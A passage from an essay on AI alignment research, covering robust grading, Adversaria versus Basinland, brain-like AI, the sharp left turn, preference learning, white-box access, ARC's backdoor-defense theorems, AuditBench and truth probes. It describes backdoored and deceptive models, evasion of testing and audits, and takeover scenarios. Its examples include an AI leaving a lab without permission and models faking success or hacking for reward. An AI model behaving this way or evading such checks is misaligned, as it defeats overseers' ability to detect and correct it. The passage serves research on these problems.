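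As evidence, he pointed out that researchers had failed to write a safe objective for human values, for making diamonds, and even for copying one strawberry and then doing nothing else. Because they had failed at the simple goals as well as the complicated one, he inferred that the difficulty lay in robust grading itself. The inference is plausible but not strong, because each task also involves a very capable agent acting in an open-ended world, which could be difficult under any design.

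Turner would instead treat the loss as a tool for shaping a network. A trainer teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may first reward it for lifting its front paws, even though that is not the final goal. The reward only has to produce useful changes at the time. On this view, a grader's mistakes about plans that never come up in training may not matter. Its judgement of a superintelligent AI late in training does not matter either, because such an AI could switch off its own learning. Supervision matters most earlier in training, when the network is also easier to supervise.

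He also suspected that demanding extreme robustness could do harm. Suppose that, in an adversarial test, an AI that cares about people wrongly believes someone is dying outside the laboratory and leaves without permission in order to help. Penalising it for leaving could make it less inclined to help people, and so less aligned than before.

Turner attacks a stronger demand than some researchers intend. After reading a draft, Paul Christiano explained that the reward need not capture human interests exactly. It could be enough for the two to correlate so closely in the states the agent can reach that the agent cannot predict where they differ. Another critic argued that giving the AI its own values does not remove the conflict with its programmers, who may see what the AI considers a clever new idea as an exploit.

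Turner offered no complete alternative. He called predicting how training shapes an AI's behaviour in new situations the main unsolved problem, and doubted that researchers would have a precise theory of it in time. His argument gives developers a good reason not to build an AI that searches for high scores from a fallible grader. But it makes alignment depend on detailed facts about how networks learn, which Christiano's approach was meant to do without. Whether this is easier depends on how much imprecision training tolerates. Turner's main evidence that it can tolerate imprecision is that people acquire humane values without aiming to maximise the reward signals in their brains. He estimated that this comparison should roughly double the odds in his favour.

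### Adversaria and Basinland

Geoffrey Irving, then chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, named two extreme answers in an October 2025 talk, which Edmund Lau and others wrote up as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*. In *Adversaria*, alignment is a security problem. Training and deployment produce capable systems that find and exploit any gap between what people specified and what they meant, so one weak point can be fatal. Partial solutions are dangerous because they create false confidence. In *Basinland*, alignment is still hard, but training tends to settle into good regions once it gets close enough. Developers can tolerate some errors and combine several partial solutions. Basinland is "not safe, only non-adversarial", so they still need monitoring.

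A worst-case standard makes sense in Adversaria, where something will seek out the equivalent of Klee and Minty's examples. In Basinland, it would lead researchers to reject methods that work. Quintin Pope's view is closer to Basinland. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), he argues that training involves adversaries much less than computer security does, and compares training to bringing up a child. That comparison is weaker for a system in use, which may face hostile users, and weaker still if the system has learned to work against its overseers.

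Irving's contrast follows a 1995 paper by Russell Impagliazzo, which described five possible worlds that differ in which unproved assumptions of complexity theory are true. Mathematicians can't choose which of those worlds they live in, but AI developers may have some influence over theirs. The write-up of Irving's talk suggests that how people train and deploy AI could determine whether alignment is adversarial. For example, a company that trains a model against its own honesty detector creates some of the pressure that defines Adversaria.

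Irving's answer to which world is the real one was "We don't know". He listed questions that might settle it, including which training regimes produce robust alignment and how optimization during deployment interacts with gaps in what people specified. He also warned that we could be in Basinland without knowing it.

In June 2026, after co-founding a research organisation called Resolution, Geoffrey Irving recorded 80,000 Hours' *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives*. He thought AI companies' alignment plans might work, but that nobody had a strong argument they would. 80,000 Hours reports that he expects a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. Until then, people can usually tell whether a model's work is good and correct its mistakes, but afterwards models will increasingly determine the feedback that trains their successors. If he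 is right, forgiving behaviour in today's training is only limited evidence for Basinland, because people can still catch many of the errors.

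## The case that results built on today's systems will expire

A safety result that relies on some structure in current systems lasts only as long as that structure does. It can lapse in three ways:

- **The feature disappears.** If developers move to latent reasoning, for example, a monitor that reads the chain of thought has nothing left to read.
- **The regularity weakens as models grow.** Many plans for supervising AI assume that people can recognise malicious behaviour once someone points it out. Paul Christiano, who has returned to ARC as executive director, wrote in *Returning to ARC* (August 2026) that even optimists about these plans typically expect that to stop being true at some point. Nobody knows when.
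- **Training pressure removes it.** Suppose good behaviour in a test is at first a sign of good intentions. If developers penalise bad behaviour in the test and keep training, the model may only learn to try harder to avoid penalties. It will then pass whatever its intentions are. Christiano thinks the last few years of evidence have made this failure look more likely.

People who expect today's results to expire do not all expect a new paradigm. A feature disappears only if developers build AI differently, but a regularity can weaken, or training can remove it, within the same paradigm.

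### Byrnes's brain-like AI

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, predicts in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that large language models will never reach superintelligence and that a learning algorithm more like the human brain's eventually will. He expects this algorithm to be a form of *model-based reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns how its surroundings work, uses that knowledge to plan, and adjusts its behaviour according to a reward.

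Byrnes's main evidence is the brain. He regards the cortex as about 100 million repeating units running a fairly uniform learning algorithm, which let people invent farming and science without anyone supplying training data. Nobody knows how this algorithm works, so at least one powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered. He guesses that it could reach human level after training on something like a single gaming graphics card. He thinks that once the approach looked relevant to general AI, reaching superintelligence would take perhaps 0–30 person-years of research, and two years at most.

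In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), Byrnes explains why safety would not carry over. Random actions would almost never found a company and run it for years, so an AI that could do this must have some way of finding the right actions. He thinks only two ways work in practice. One is imitation, where the system predicts what a skilled person would do and does the same. The other is *consequentialism*, where the system has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them. He claims that language models get their abilities almost entirely from imitation, and are not ruthless by default because the people they imitate are not. A consequentialist system lacks this protection, so if it is given the rule "it's bad to lie", it tends to act on "it's bad to get caught lying" instead.

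In *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2025, Byrnes wrote that aligning brain-like AI has somewhat more in common with aligning the agents that learned Atari games and Go in the 2010s than with aligning language models. If so, much of what researchers learn from language models will not apply to brain-like AI, and they may not have time to start again. Byrnes expects brain-like AI to go from obscurity to superintelligence before anyone deploys it, so he wants researchers to prepare while it is still good only for toy demonstrations.

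Byrnes also applies his argument to language models that developers manage to push far beyond human knowledge. He imagines sealing millions of them in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To progress as human civilisation has, they would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. Byrnes thinks they would have to select ideas by their consequences, and that over time this would dilute the influence of pretraining. A reader replied that people also learn from consequences, but have social instincts that stop most of them from being ruthless, and asked whether a model could acquire both by imitation. Byrnes doubts that imitation can capture how a person learns something new, as opposed to what the person knows before and after. Whether he is right is an empirical question, and the example of the brain does not settle it.

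That example also doesn't show that the brain's algorithm is easy to find, or that two years would be enough to exploit it. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with a lot of profit at stake, though he gives a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases. In February 2026 he told Liron Shapira, in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, that he should never have said language models would "plateau", because they can keep improving in some respects while remaining weaker than people in others. He added that if he had been forced to guess earlier, he would probably have underestimated what they can do now.

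Byrnes recommends that different researchers prepare for different classes of algorithm, since nobody knows which will produce general AI, and he thinks brain-like AI gets far too little attention. This approach still makes assumptions about the system. Byrnes says that expecting language models to resemble reinforcement-learning agents because both are AI is like expecting a frogfish to resemble a human because both are animals. His own research makes detailed assumptions about a system that nobody has built, and most of it would lose its purpose if language models turned out to be enough for general AI. The prospect of a new paradigm can therefore justify betting on a different structure as easily as it can justify a general problem statement.

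### Soares and the sharp left turn

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, bases his case on a prediction in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that AI systems will at some point start to work very well in domains far from their training. These include domains that would let them reshape the world in ways that humans can but chimpanzees can't. He called this the *sharp left turn* and expected that a system's alignment would fail to generalise along with its capabilities. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, he went through current research proposals to explain why he thought the field was neglecting the problem.

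*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* reproduces a related argument that he and Eliezer Yudkowsky made in material accompanying their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers have to align an AI before it is able to kill everyone or resist correction, and the alignment must still hold in the conditions that follow once it has that ability. Even if the architecture never changes, no earlier test can fully reproduce those conditions, because an attempt to take over during the test would not succeed.

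People who are much less pessimistic share part of this concern. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as writing that problems seem particularly likely when AI systems become more powerful than humans, because many more actions, including deception, are then available to them.

The claim that alignment will predictably fail at this point, and not just that it might, needs an explanation of what changes inside the system and why that change makes a particular method fail. For instance, a model might begin to design its own ways of thinking, which gradient descent never directly shaped. But a method could in principle follow that process too, and a model that was aligned until then would have a reason to keep its new ways of thinking aligned. Soares has identified a condition that today's evidence cannot fully cover, which is a good reason to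 distrust confident extrapolation but a much weaker reason to expect any specific result to fail.

Some writers conclude that researchers must study capable agents in general. *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* calls for techniques that work on agents that correctly believe they could defeat all of humanity. It points out that an ordinary experiment does not contain an intelligent adversary that knows about the experimenter and fakes the data. *The facade of AI safety will crumble* advises readers to ignore the psychology of current models and study the work that any intelligence does, rather than the "silly details" of how systems happen to do it in 2026.

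Byrnes's argument about improbable achievements shows what such work can offer. It applies to any system that achieves difficult things, and it gives a reason to look for a search process with goals. But researchers would need to know how a given system works to find those goals in it or change them. Christiano also reports that current models are already fully aware when someone is evaluating them, so experimenters can study some forms of strategic behaviour now, though not in an agent that could win against them.

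*My research agenda and work* takes a position between the two. Its author tries to predict how developers will extend language models into AI capable of taking over, and to plan alignment for those systems. Developers might, for example, add continuous learning and better control over the models' own thinking. The plan uses the strengths of language models without assuming they will stay as they are. The author thinks this is the most likely route to such AI, but grants that something like Byrnes's scenario could overtake it.

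### What carried over from the agents of 2016 to 2019

AI safety research has already gone through one large paradigm shift. In the late 2010s, many of its experiments used small reinforcement-learning agents that started with no knowledge and learned by trial and error in simple simulated worlds.

In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind built a set of simple worlds from squares on a grid. In one of them, a box blocks the agent's way to a goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where nobody can get it out, while a slightly longer route leaves it movable. The reward does not depend on the box. A separate score, hidden from the agent, records whether the agent avoided the irreversible move. Leike and colleagues tried two standard learning algorithms on the whole set, and neither solved it satisfactorily.

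Other researchers designed penalties to prevent such side effects. In one version, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, the agent loses reward in proportion to

average over states *s′* of max(*R*(*b*, *s′*) − *R*(*s*, *s′*), 0).

Here *s* is the current state of the world, *b* is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing, and *R*(*x*, *y*) measures how easily the agent can get from *x* to *y*. Pushing the box into the corner makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable, so the penalty is large. Alex Turner developed a related penalty for changes in how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals.

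Learning from human preferences came out of the same period. In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and asked which was better. They trained a second model to assign rewards so that the probability of a person preferring clip *A* to clip *B* was

*e*^*r*(*A*) / (*e*^*r*(*A*) + *e*^*r*(*B*)),

where *r*(*A*) is the total predicted reward in clip *A*. If *A* scores two points higher than *B*, for example, the model predicts that people will choose it about 88% of the time. The agent then learned by ordinary reinforcement learning on the predicted rewards. The method worked on Atari games and simulated robots, and about 900 comparisons were enough to teach one robot a backflip.

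OpenAI applied the method to a language model in 2019, with people comparing pieces of text instead of clips. In 2022, it reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained partly with this method to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The method became a standard part of training chatbots, but side-effect penalties like those described above did not.

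The difference lies largely in what each method needs. Learning from preferences needs outputs that people can compare and a model that training can change, and language models provide both. The reachability penalty needs a measure of which states the agent can still reach and a clear definition of "doing nothing". Both are easy to define on a small grid but hard to define for a model that writes software or gives advice. Pretraining also does part of what the penalty was meant to do, because a language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people mind, while a gridworld agent has no way of knowing that people would mind about the box. Preference training also made chatbots more useful, which gave companies a commercial reason to improve it.

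When developers apply the method to language models, they usually add a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model, which would make no sense for an agent trained from scratch. A technique can also survive a change of paradigm without becoming safer, and this one kept a known weakness. In 2017, a simulated robot hand learned to look as if it were holding an object by placing itself between the object and the camera. Christiano now worries about a more dangerous version of the same problem, in which models only appear to succeed at a task.

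Conversely, the gridworlds asked questions that outlived the agents they tested. One checks whether an agent behaves differently when its supervisor is absent, and another whether it exploits a faulty reward. Both questions apply directly to current models. (If Byrnes is right about the next paradigm, some of the old penalties may become relevant again too.)

Two examples chosen in hindsight can't show what share of today's results will survive, but they do count against the view that results tied to one paradigm always expire with it. They are also a reason to ask which features of a system a method depends on, since a technique first shown on Atari games turned out to need very little that was specific to them.

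### What remains, and for how long it is needed

When a result expires, researchers may still keep the experimental methods, the list of failures and a better understanding of how training works. Looking back on *Prosaic AI alignment*, his 2016 essay on how advanced AI might be built, Christiano thinks he focused too much on inventing methods and underrated scientific understanding, which he now thinks should be the large majority of alignment work. How much this knowledge helps depends on how much time researchers have to use it. If a new kind of AI takes ten years to mature, they can adapt what they know, but if it takes two, as Byrnes expects, they may need something that already works.

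Another reply is that a result may only need to hold until AI systems can do alignment research themselves, since they could then find methods for aligning their successors. For this to work, the AI must be capable enough to make real progress, people must be able to tell good work from bad, and the new methods must be ready before there is AI that the old ones cannot control.

Byrnes thinks the plan is close to hopeless for the paradigm he expects. He argues that an unaligned AI would at best care about impressing people, which incorrect ideas about alignment often do. He also thinks that by the time such an AI could contribute to alignment research, it would find inventing superintelligence much easier. That objection assumes very fast progress. If language models continue to improve gradually, they could be useful and still under control for longer.

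Christiano is more hopeful than Byrnes, but he does not want to leave the problem to future AI. He sees a 20–30% chance that existing methods for alignment and control break down before broadly superhuman AI. When a reader objected that these methods already fail to align current models, Christiano explained that he meant people could no longer use them to get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. He also thinks it fairly likely that AI takes over because developers apply the methods badly, even though the methods could in principle have kept working.

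If the methods break down, he expects that even a successful effort to buy time would yield months or years, not decades. AI research on conceptual questions might still be "slop" that only looks good in the short term, and people would be too busy with immediate threats to check much of it. He therefore wants some researchers to look for new approaches now. He gives current methods a 70–80% chance of scaling that far, which makes them well worth improving, but the remaining 20–30% is far too high to ignore.

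### How much the paradigm may change

The case that these results will expire is weaker if AI's basic design changes slowly. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimates the pace of change in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He counts nine years since the transformer and sixteen since modern deep learning, and applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted *a* years has a probability of *a*/(*a* + *t*) of lasting another *t* years. This gives a median wait of nine more years for a shift as large as the transformer, with a 25% chance of one within three years. For a shift as large as deep learning, the median wait is sixteen years, with about a 25% chance of one within five.

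Alexander used these figures to argue that general AI could be close even if it needs a new paradigm, but they also give a rough idea of how long safety results might stay relevant. By this rule, a result that depends on transformers has about a 36% chance of facing a comparable shift within five years, compared with about 24% for one that depends only on deep learning. Each figure comes from a single interval, so neither deserves much confidence. Alexander thinks the growing number of researchers could bring the next shift sooner, but he also thinks AI companies will not risk a new paradigm while larger language models keep giving better results. Once they switched, they could quickly use their existing computing power for the new design, so safety researchers might get little warning.

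Christiano's record suggests even more continuity. In a 2016 essay, written before transformers existed, he thought it plausible that a large neural network could replicate fast human thinking. He also thought it plausible that developers could connect the network to simple mechanisms such as memory and attention, then use some variant of reinforcement learning to train the combination to think at a human level. In August 2026 he judged that the essay described 2026 well. He suspects the changes between now and broadly superhuman AI will, if anything, be smaller than those of the past ten years.

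This is a respectable forecast, although Christiano is assessing his own work and the description is broad enough to fit many possible designs. The passage he quotes mentions neither pretraining on human text nor reasoning in readable language. Someone who had relied only on neural networks and reinforcement learning in 2016 would have chosen well. We can infer much less from the forecast about whether the more specific features today's methods use will last another ten years.

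A stable paradigm wouldn't be enough to keep those methods working either. Christiano argues that a model that would try to take over the US government need not differ in any conceptually surprising way from one that tries to hack into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get reward. It only has to be smarter. Since he expects the design of AI to change so little, his 20–30% seems to reflect mainly what greater capability and training pressure could do to existing methods.

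## What access to the weights changes

Developers would still have white-box access under the new paradigm that Byrnes expects. A brain-like AI would run on ordinary computers, so they could pause it, copy it and read every number it stores. This access is a large advantage and among the safest things to assume about future AI, but it is less clear how much developers can do with it.

### Optimizing, inspecting and understanding

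People use "white box" for at least three different abilities. Suppose the company with the faulty software holds the weights of the system that reports a successful repair. The company can *optimize* the system by running gradient descent on a loss that scores its reports, without knowing what any of the weights does. It can *inspect* the system by recording its activations as it writes the report, or by changing some of them and running it again. The company *understands* the system if it can say what those activations stand for and use that to predict what the system will report in an untried case. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can optimize and inspect the system immediately, but understanding it takes research that may not succeed.

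Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, was so tired of arguments about the term that he asked people to stop using it. He hoped everyone could accept two facts instead. The first is that developers can look at all of a language model's billions of weights and activations and run gradient descent on the weights, which nobody can do with even a mouse's brain. The second is that if a model reliably answers "apple" to some prompt, it might take decades of work to explain why it doesn't answer "banana", whereas the designers of an aeroplane that tends to pitch left in thin air could explain the fault much sooner. Byrnes thought neither fact was enough by itself to make anyone optimistic or pessimistic.

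One reader guessed that researchers would have rigorous tools for the "apple" question in less than ten years, provided developers did not keep switching to architectures with entirely different mechanisms. An explanation of one kind of network may be useless for the next, whereas optimization by gradient descent works on almost any network.

### The dispute over "AI is easy to control"

Byrnes was responding to "AI is easy to control", a 2023 essay by Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose that put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. One of its arguments compares AI developers with parents. Parents can influence a child's brain only from the outside, by example, reward and punishment, and most children still become reasonably kind adults. If parents could observe and modify everything in the brain, an algorithm could calculate which changes to its connections would produce the behaviour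 they wanted. Pope and Belrose think developers can already do this with AI systems.

Soares (2023) wrote *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* after skimming the essay. He objected that having a network's weights is very far from understanding what goes on inside it. He agreed that access to the weights was a reason for hope, but thought the slow pace of interpretability research (the study of how networks work internally) undermined that hope. He also expected that researchers who came to understand networks would learn how to make them much more capable before learning how to align them. He thought people's first theory of how an AI thinks would probably fail once the AI became superintelligent, as Newtonian mechanics fails at high energies.

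Pope replied that Soares had missed the point. He and Belrose meant that optimization controls a system better when it has access to the system's internals, even if the person doing it has no idea how the system works. Pope said this had almost nothing to do with interpretability.

Pope is clearly right on this narrow claim. A developer who changed a billion weights one at a time to learn how the loss depends on each would need about a billion runs. Standard methods for calculating gradients give all billion answers with roughly the computation of a few runs, and a parent has no comparable method.

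Byrnes raised a separate objection, that the essay would not apply to AI trained very differently from current language models. Pope and Belrose argued that gradient descent would break up the circuitry behind a secret plan to kill people and reuse it to improve performance. But a person can have a secret desire for years without acting on it, and the brain doesn't necessarily overwrite it. Byrnes suspected that the brain edits desires with a much cruder learning rule than gradient descent. The essay also relied on repeating experiments after resetting the AI's memory. An AI that keeps learning, as people do, may no longer be the system the experimenters tested.

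Belrose flatly denied that the argument required anything like a language model. She thought it would hold in a very wide range of cases, as long as developers aligned AI with white-box optimization and not just prompts or external rewards. If the AI kept learning, developers could test this by letting it learn for a while in different environments and watching what happened.

If Belrose is right, her argument is much more general than most attempts to exploit structure. It depends on gradient descent, but not on transformers, human text or readable reasoning. Its main weakness would also be the same for every system that developers train on behaviour, whatever the paradigm.

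### What the loss leaves open

The loss usually measures only what a model does on its training inputs. Write it as

*L*(*w*) = average over training inputs *x* of ℓ(*f*_*w*(*x*), *x*),

where *f*_*w*(*x*) is the output of a model with weights *w*, and ℓ scores that output. Like the SmartVault's two reporters when people label every example correctly, any two models that give the same output on every training input have the same loss. If that loss is also the lowest possible, the gradient is zero for both, and further training on the same loss changes neither. Developers therefore have precise control over the behaviour they measure and only indirect control over the rest.

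*Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* (2024) applies this to AI that could carry out research on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The report argues that training on behaviour leaves many degrees of freedom in such an AI's goals. The AI would also have to learn new facts and skills during the project, so it would face situations its training did not cover. A researcher who responded to Pope and Belrose gave the example of a person who presses a thumbs-up button whenever an answer makes them happy. A model could come to value either the person's happiness or the button press, and both would fit every training example. The two ideas may be about equally simple to a model that already knows a lot about the world.

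In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reject one argument that turns this into a prediction. The argument is that an AI that schemes against its developers could have any of a huge variety of goals, while one that does not scheme must have benign motives, so training is more likely to produce a schemer. Belrose and Pope are right that a count of possibilities is not a probability. For example, if a network learns a yes-or-no rule about strings of ten bits from 1,000 of the 1,024 possible strings, about 17 million rules (2²⁴) fit all the examples and differ only on the other 24 strings. If training picked one of these rules at random, the network would get about half of the 24 strings right. But when the true rule is simple, a trained network often does far better, because training favours some rules over others.

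That answers the counting argument, but it doesn't show that training favours honest models over dishonest ones, which Pope and Belrose's claim about the secret plan requires. Training plausibly disfavours a secret plan that contributes nothing to the model's useful work. This is less plausible if the model does well in training *because* it is planning to avoid detection, since the circuitry that does the planning then also lowers the loss.

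Developers can also include the model's internal activations in the loss, for instance by penalising a pattern they associate with lying. This uses white-box access more fully than training on behaviour does. But Soares's objection applies again, because the penalty is only as good as the developers' understanding of what the pattern means.

### One bad input in a trillion

Inspecting a model's weights can help a lot when its loss and outputs reveal nothing. For example, suppose a model takes 40-bit inputs and behaves well on all but one, which someone chose at random and kept secret. There are 2⁴⁰ possible inputs, or about 1.1 trillion.

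A tester with black-box access can only try inputs. Each normal answer rules out only the input that was tried, so it doesn't help the tester choose the next one. After *q* different queries, the chance of having found the secret input is *q*/2⁴⁰. A billion queries give a chance of less than 0.1%, and at a thousand queries a second the search would take about 17 years on average. A tester who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the model had a secret input should still think there is a 49.98% chance after a billion normal answers.

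A tester who can read the weights may find the 40 stored bits, and the step that compares them with the input, without running the model. Understanding only part of the network can be enough. Suppose the network counts how many input bits match the secret and misbehaves only when the count is 40. The output is the same for every lower count, so neither queries nor gradients of the output help. But if the tester can read the count, they can flip the input bits one at a time and keep each change that raises it, which gives the secret input after at most 40 flips. They need to know which of the network's many activations is the count, and if the computation is hard to analyse, having the weights may save no work.

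The example is deliberately extreme. If a model misbehaved on one in 10,000 of the inputs that testers can produce, they would have a 95% chance of finding a case with 30,000 random queries. Black-box testing is therefore weak against rare, specific triggers and much stronger against broad ones. However, testers cannot produce some broad triggers, such as a real opportunity to escape human control. Soares expects AI to have many ways to tell real opportunities from simulated ones.

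### What ARC proved about backdoors

A *backdoor* is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on inputs that activate a secret trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask when a defender who has a complete description of the model can recognise the trigger as it comes in. They define success by a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

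1. The attacker chooses a probability distribution *D* over inputs and an original function *f* from a class *F*.
2. Chance picks the trigger *x*\* from *D*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from *F*. It must give a different answer from *f* on *x*\*, but the probability that the two differ on a random input from *D* can be at most ε.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

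The class *F* is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, including attackers who know the strategy. This is a worst-case standard with white-box access, and the choice of *F* determines how general the claim is.

The defender is shown the suspicious input, which makes the task easier than finding the trigger. The task was set up this way because Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir had shown in 2022 that some backdoors are undetectable to a defender who has only the model. Even with white-box access, telling the backdoored model from the original can be computationally infeasible. The trigger has to be random for a similar reason. If the attacker could choose it, or knew it before choosing the original model *f*, the attacker could prevent the defender from telling the trigger from an ordinary input.

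If the defender has unlimited computing power, the answer depends almost entirely on the *VC dimension* of *F*. This is the largest number of inputs on which functions in *F* can produce every possible combination of answers, and it measures how flexible the class is. For a class of dimension *d*, the best achievable confidence is

max(½, 1 − Θ(*d*ε)),

where Θ leaves out a constant factor. The defender therefore wins almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/*d*. To do so, the defender takes the model's answers on a small random sample of inputs and uses them to predict the answer that an ordinary member of *F* would give on the suspicious input. After repeating this with fresh samples, the defender rejects the input if most predictions disagree with the model's actual answer. The samples must be small so that most of them contain no input on which the attacker changed the answer.

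In the 40-bit example, with every input equally likely, ε is 2⁻⁴⁰. If *d* is a billion, the bound in the proof is about 15*d*ε, so the defender fails at most about 1.4% of the time. A defender who would almost certainly never find the secret input could therefore usually recognise it when shown it. This strategy does not need the weights, because it uses only the model's answers and the knowledge that the function belongs to a limited class.

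However, the strategy takes exponential time. When the defender must work in polynomial time, whether defense is possible depends on the class of functions. A class is efficiently defendable if an efficient algorithm can learn any function in it from random examples. But Christiano and colleagues prove that the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which covers practically any computation of manageable size, is not efficiently defendable if certain cryptographic tools exist, including a strong form of program obfuscation. In that case, no efficient strategy does meaningfully better than guessing, even though the defender has the whole circuit and the triggering input.

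Decision trees are much more promising. A decision tree reads one bit of the input at a time, and the value of each bit determines which bit it reads next, until it reaches a *leaf* that gives the output. The defender counts how many bits the tree read before reaching a leaf and rejects the input if there were too many.

The 40-bit example shows why this works. Suppose *f* reads *j* bits before it answers on the trigger, and *f*\* reads *k*. Every input that matches the trigger on those bits gets the same two conflicting answers, so the trees differ on at least a fraction 2^−(*j*+*k*) of inputs. If they may differ on only one input in 2⁴⁰, then *j* + *k* must be at least 40, and at least one tree must read 20 bits or more. But if a tree has 1,000 leaves, a random input has at most a 1,000/2²⁰ chance, or about 0.1%, of reaching a leaf at depth 20 or more. The trigger was random when the attacker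 chose *f*, so the original tree is very unlikely to have the long path. A path of 20 bits is therefore strong evidence of tampering, and the defender can check for it in the time it takes to run the tree once.

The paper calls a defence *mechanistic* if it uses the way a function computes its answer, as this one does. It has few other examples. For logical formulas, checking whether any part receives an unusual combination of inputs can fail. In one counterexample, every part receives ordinary-looking inputs, but rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a part that is almost never active. So a defender who has the whole formula may still need to find the right form in which to analyse it. ARC's later attempts to estimate a network's behaviour from its weights face the same difficulty on a much larger scale.

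The theorems suggest that access and structure can partly substitute for each other. The learning strategy works without the weights if the class is simple enough, but even full access may not help if the class includes all programs. This is a good argument against stating the problem for arbitrary programs when a narrower class would do. It doesn't prove that trained networks are easy to defend, because nobody has shown that they belong to a class as convenient as decision trees. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether even shallow circuits, in which the number of sequential steps grows only logarithmically with input length, are efficiently defendable.

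They studied backdoors as an analogy for a model that cooperates when it detects signs of training and stops when those signs are missing. They note that the analogy is imperfect, because such a model need not work with a randomly chosen trigger. Its behaviour would come from its architecture and training data. They also doubt that learning-based defences would carry over, since a similar learning process would have produced the deception. A mechanistic defence might do better if it could identify how the model detects that it is in training.

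Ordinary training is unlikely to produce the cryptographic construction in their proof, but they think a trained network could well be obfuscated in a looser sense. But developers also have the training data and a record of the whole training process. Even in the hard case for circuits, detection becomes easy if the defender also knows one secret value that the attacker used to build the function. Knowing how a model was made could therefore matter as much as having its weights.

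### What happens when auditors try both

*AuditBench* (Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tests which tools find hidden behaviour in today's language models, which theorems about circuits can't show. It uses 56 models with hidden behaviours, some subtle and some overt, that were trained not to confess to them. The paper gives an investigator agent, an AI that conducts an audit by itself, different sets of tools and measures how often it succeeds with each.

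White-box interpretability tools could help, but the agent did best with black-box tools. The most effective of these used other models to generate many different prompts for the model being investigated. Some tools performed well on their own but did not make the agent more successful, which the paper calls a *tool-to-agent gap*.

This is direct evidence for Soares's point that having the weights is different from knowing what to do with them. Pope's claim was about training a model, not auditing one, so this evidence doesn't conflict with it. It also doesn't show that auditors can do without the weights, because someone with white-box access can also use every black-box tool, and a more skilled investigator might get more out of the same internal evidence. The success of varied prompts also suggests that many of the implanted behaviours had triggers broad enough for a good set of questions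 to reach. Prompting of this kind would not find a behaviour triggered by a single secret input among a trillion.

The training method also made a large difference. Models that learned their behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from demonstrations, and better adversarial training made auditing harder still. A ranking of tools on these 56 models could therefore change for a model that is better at hiding what it does. White-box tools will be most valuable if they lose less power than prompting does as concealment improves, which depends partly on how reliable measures such as truth probes turn out to be.

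### Who should assume black-box access

Assuming black-box access is realistic for an outside auditor who can only query a company's model. An adversarial standard also makes sense if the company has a commercial reason to hide problems or the model may recognise that it is being tested. The auditor can still usefully estimate how often the model misbehaves on inputs like those tested, but cannot rule out rare inputs that trigger misbehaviour.

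Someone who downloads weights from an untrusted source can read all of them, but someone else may have designed the model to be hard to interpret. The negative result about circuits therefore applies directly to this case.

A developer who trained the model and kept the records has much less reason to assume either kind of adversary. Under a black-box formulation, this developer would ignore gradients, activations and training history, which any successor to today's networks would probably still provide. It would be more useful to assume that the internals are available but hard to interpret, and to be more pessimistic if training has rewarded the model for evading the tools that inspect it.

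## Whether structure found inside transformers is reliable and carries over

An auditor needs a truth probe to work on claims that nobody can check, which depends on how the model represents what it knows. A developer who wants to reuse the method on the next model also needs that model to represent what it knows in a similar way.

### Concepts as directions

Most work on probes relies on the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that a network represents many concepts as directions in the space of its activations. At each layer, a large transformer holds several thousand activations for every word or word fragment (*token*) that it processes. If *h* is the list of these numbers, the hypothesis is that

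*h* ≈ *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + … + *a*ₖ*v*ₖ,

where each *v* is the direction for one concept and each *a* measures how strongly that concept is present. Only a few of the *a*'s need to be large at any moment, so a network can have more concepts than activations.

If this is right, researchers can read a concept with a linear probe whose weights are the entries of *v*. They can also try to change the concept by adding a multiple of *v* to *h*, which is called *steering*. For example, with two activations, if *v* is (0.6, 0.8) and *h* is (2, 1), the reading is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, and adding 3*v* to *h* raises it to 5.

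A successful probe shows that information is available in a model's activations, but not that the model uses it when it answers. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found a direction that separated true from false statements in every domain they tested. Steering along it slightly worsened the model's answers, while domain-specific directions steered more effectively.

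ARC's rules allow a predictor whose activations contain no directions that correspond to concepts. Researchers who use probes assume that real networks have such directions and that one of them corresponds to truth.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

Collin Burns put his case for using the incidental properties of deep learning into practice with a method called *Contrast-Consistent Search* (CCS). Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used it to look for a truth direction without telling the method which statements were true. They assumed that few features other than truth would always take opposite values for a statement and its negation. The method has four steps:

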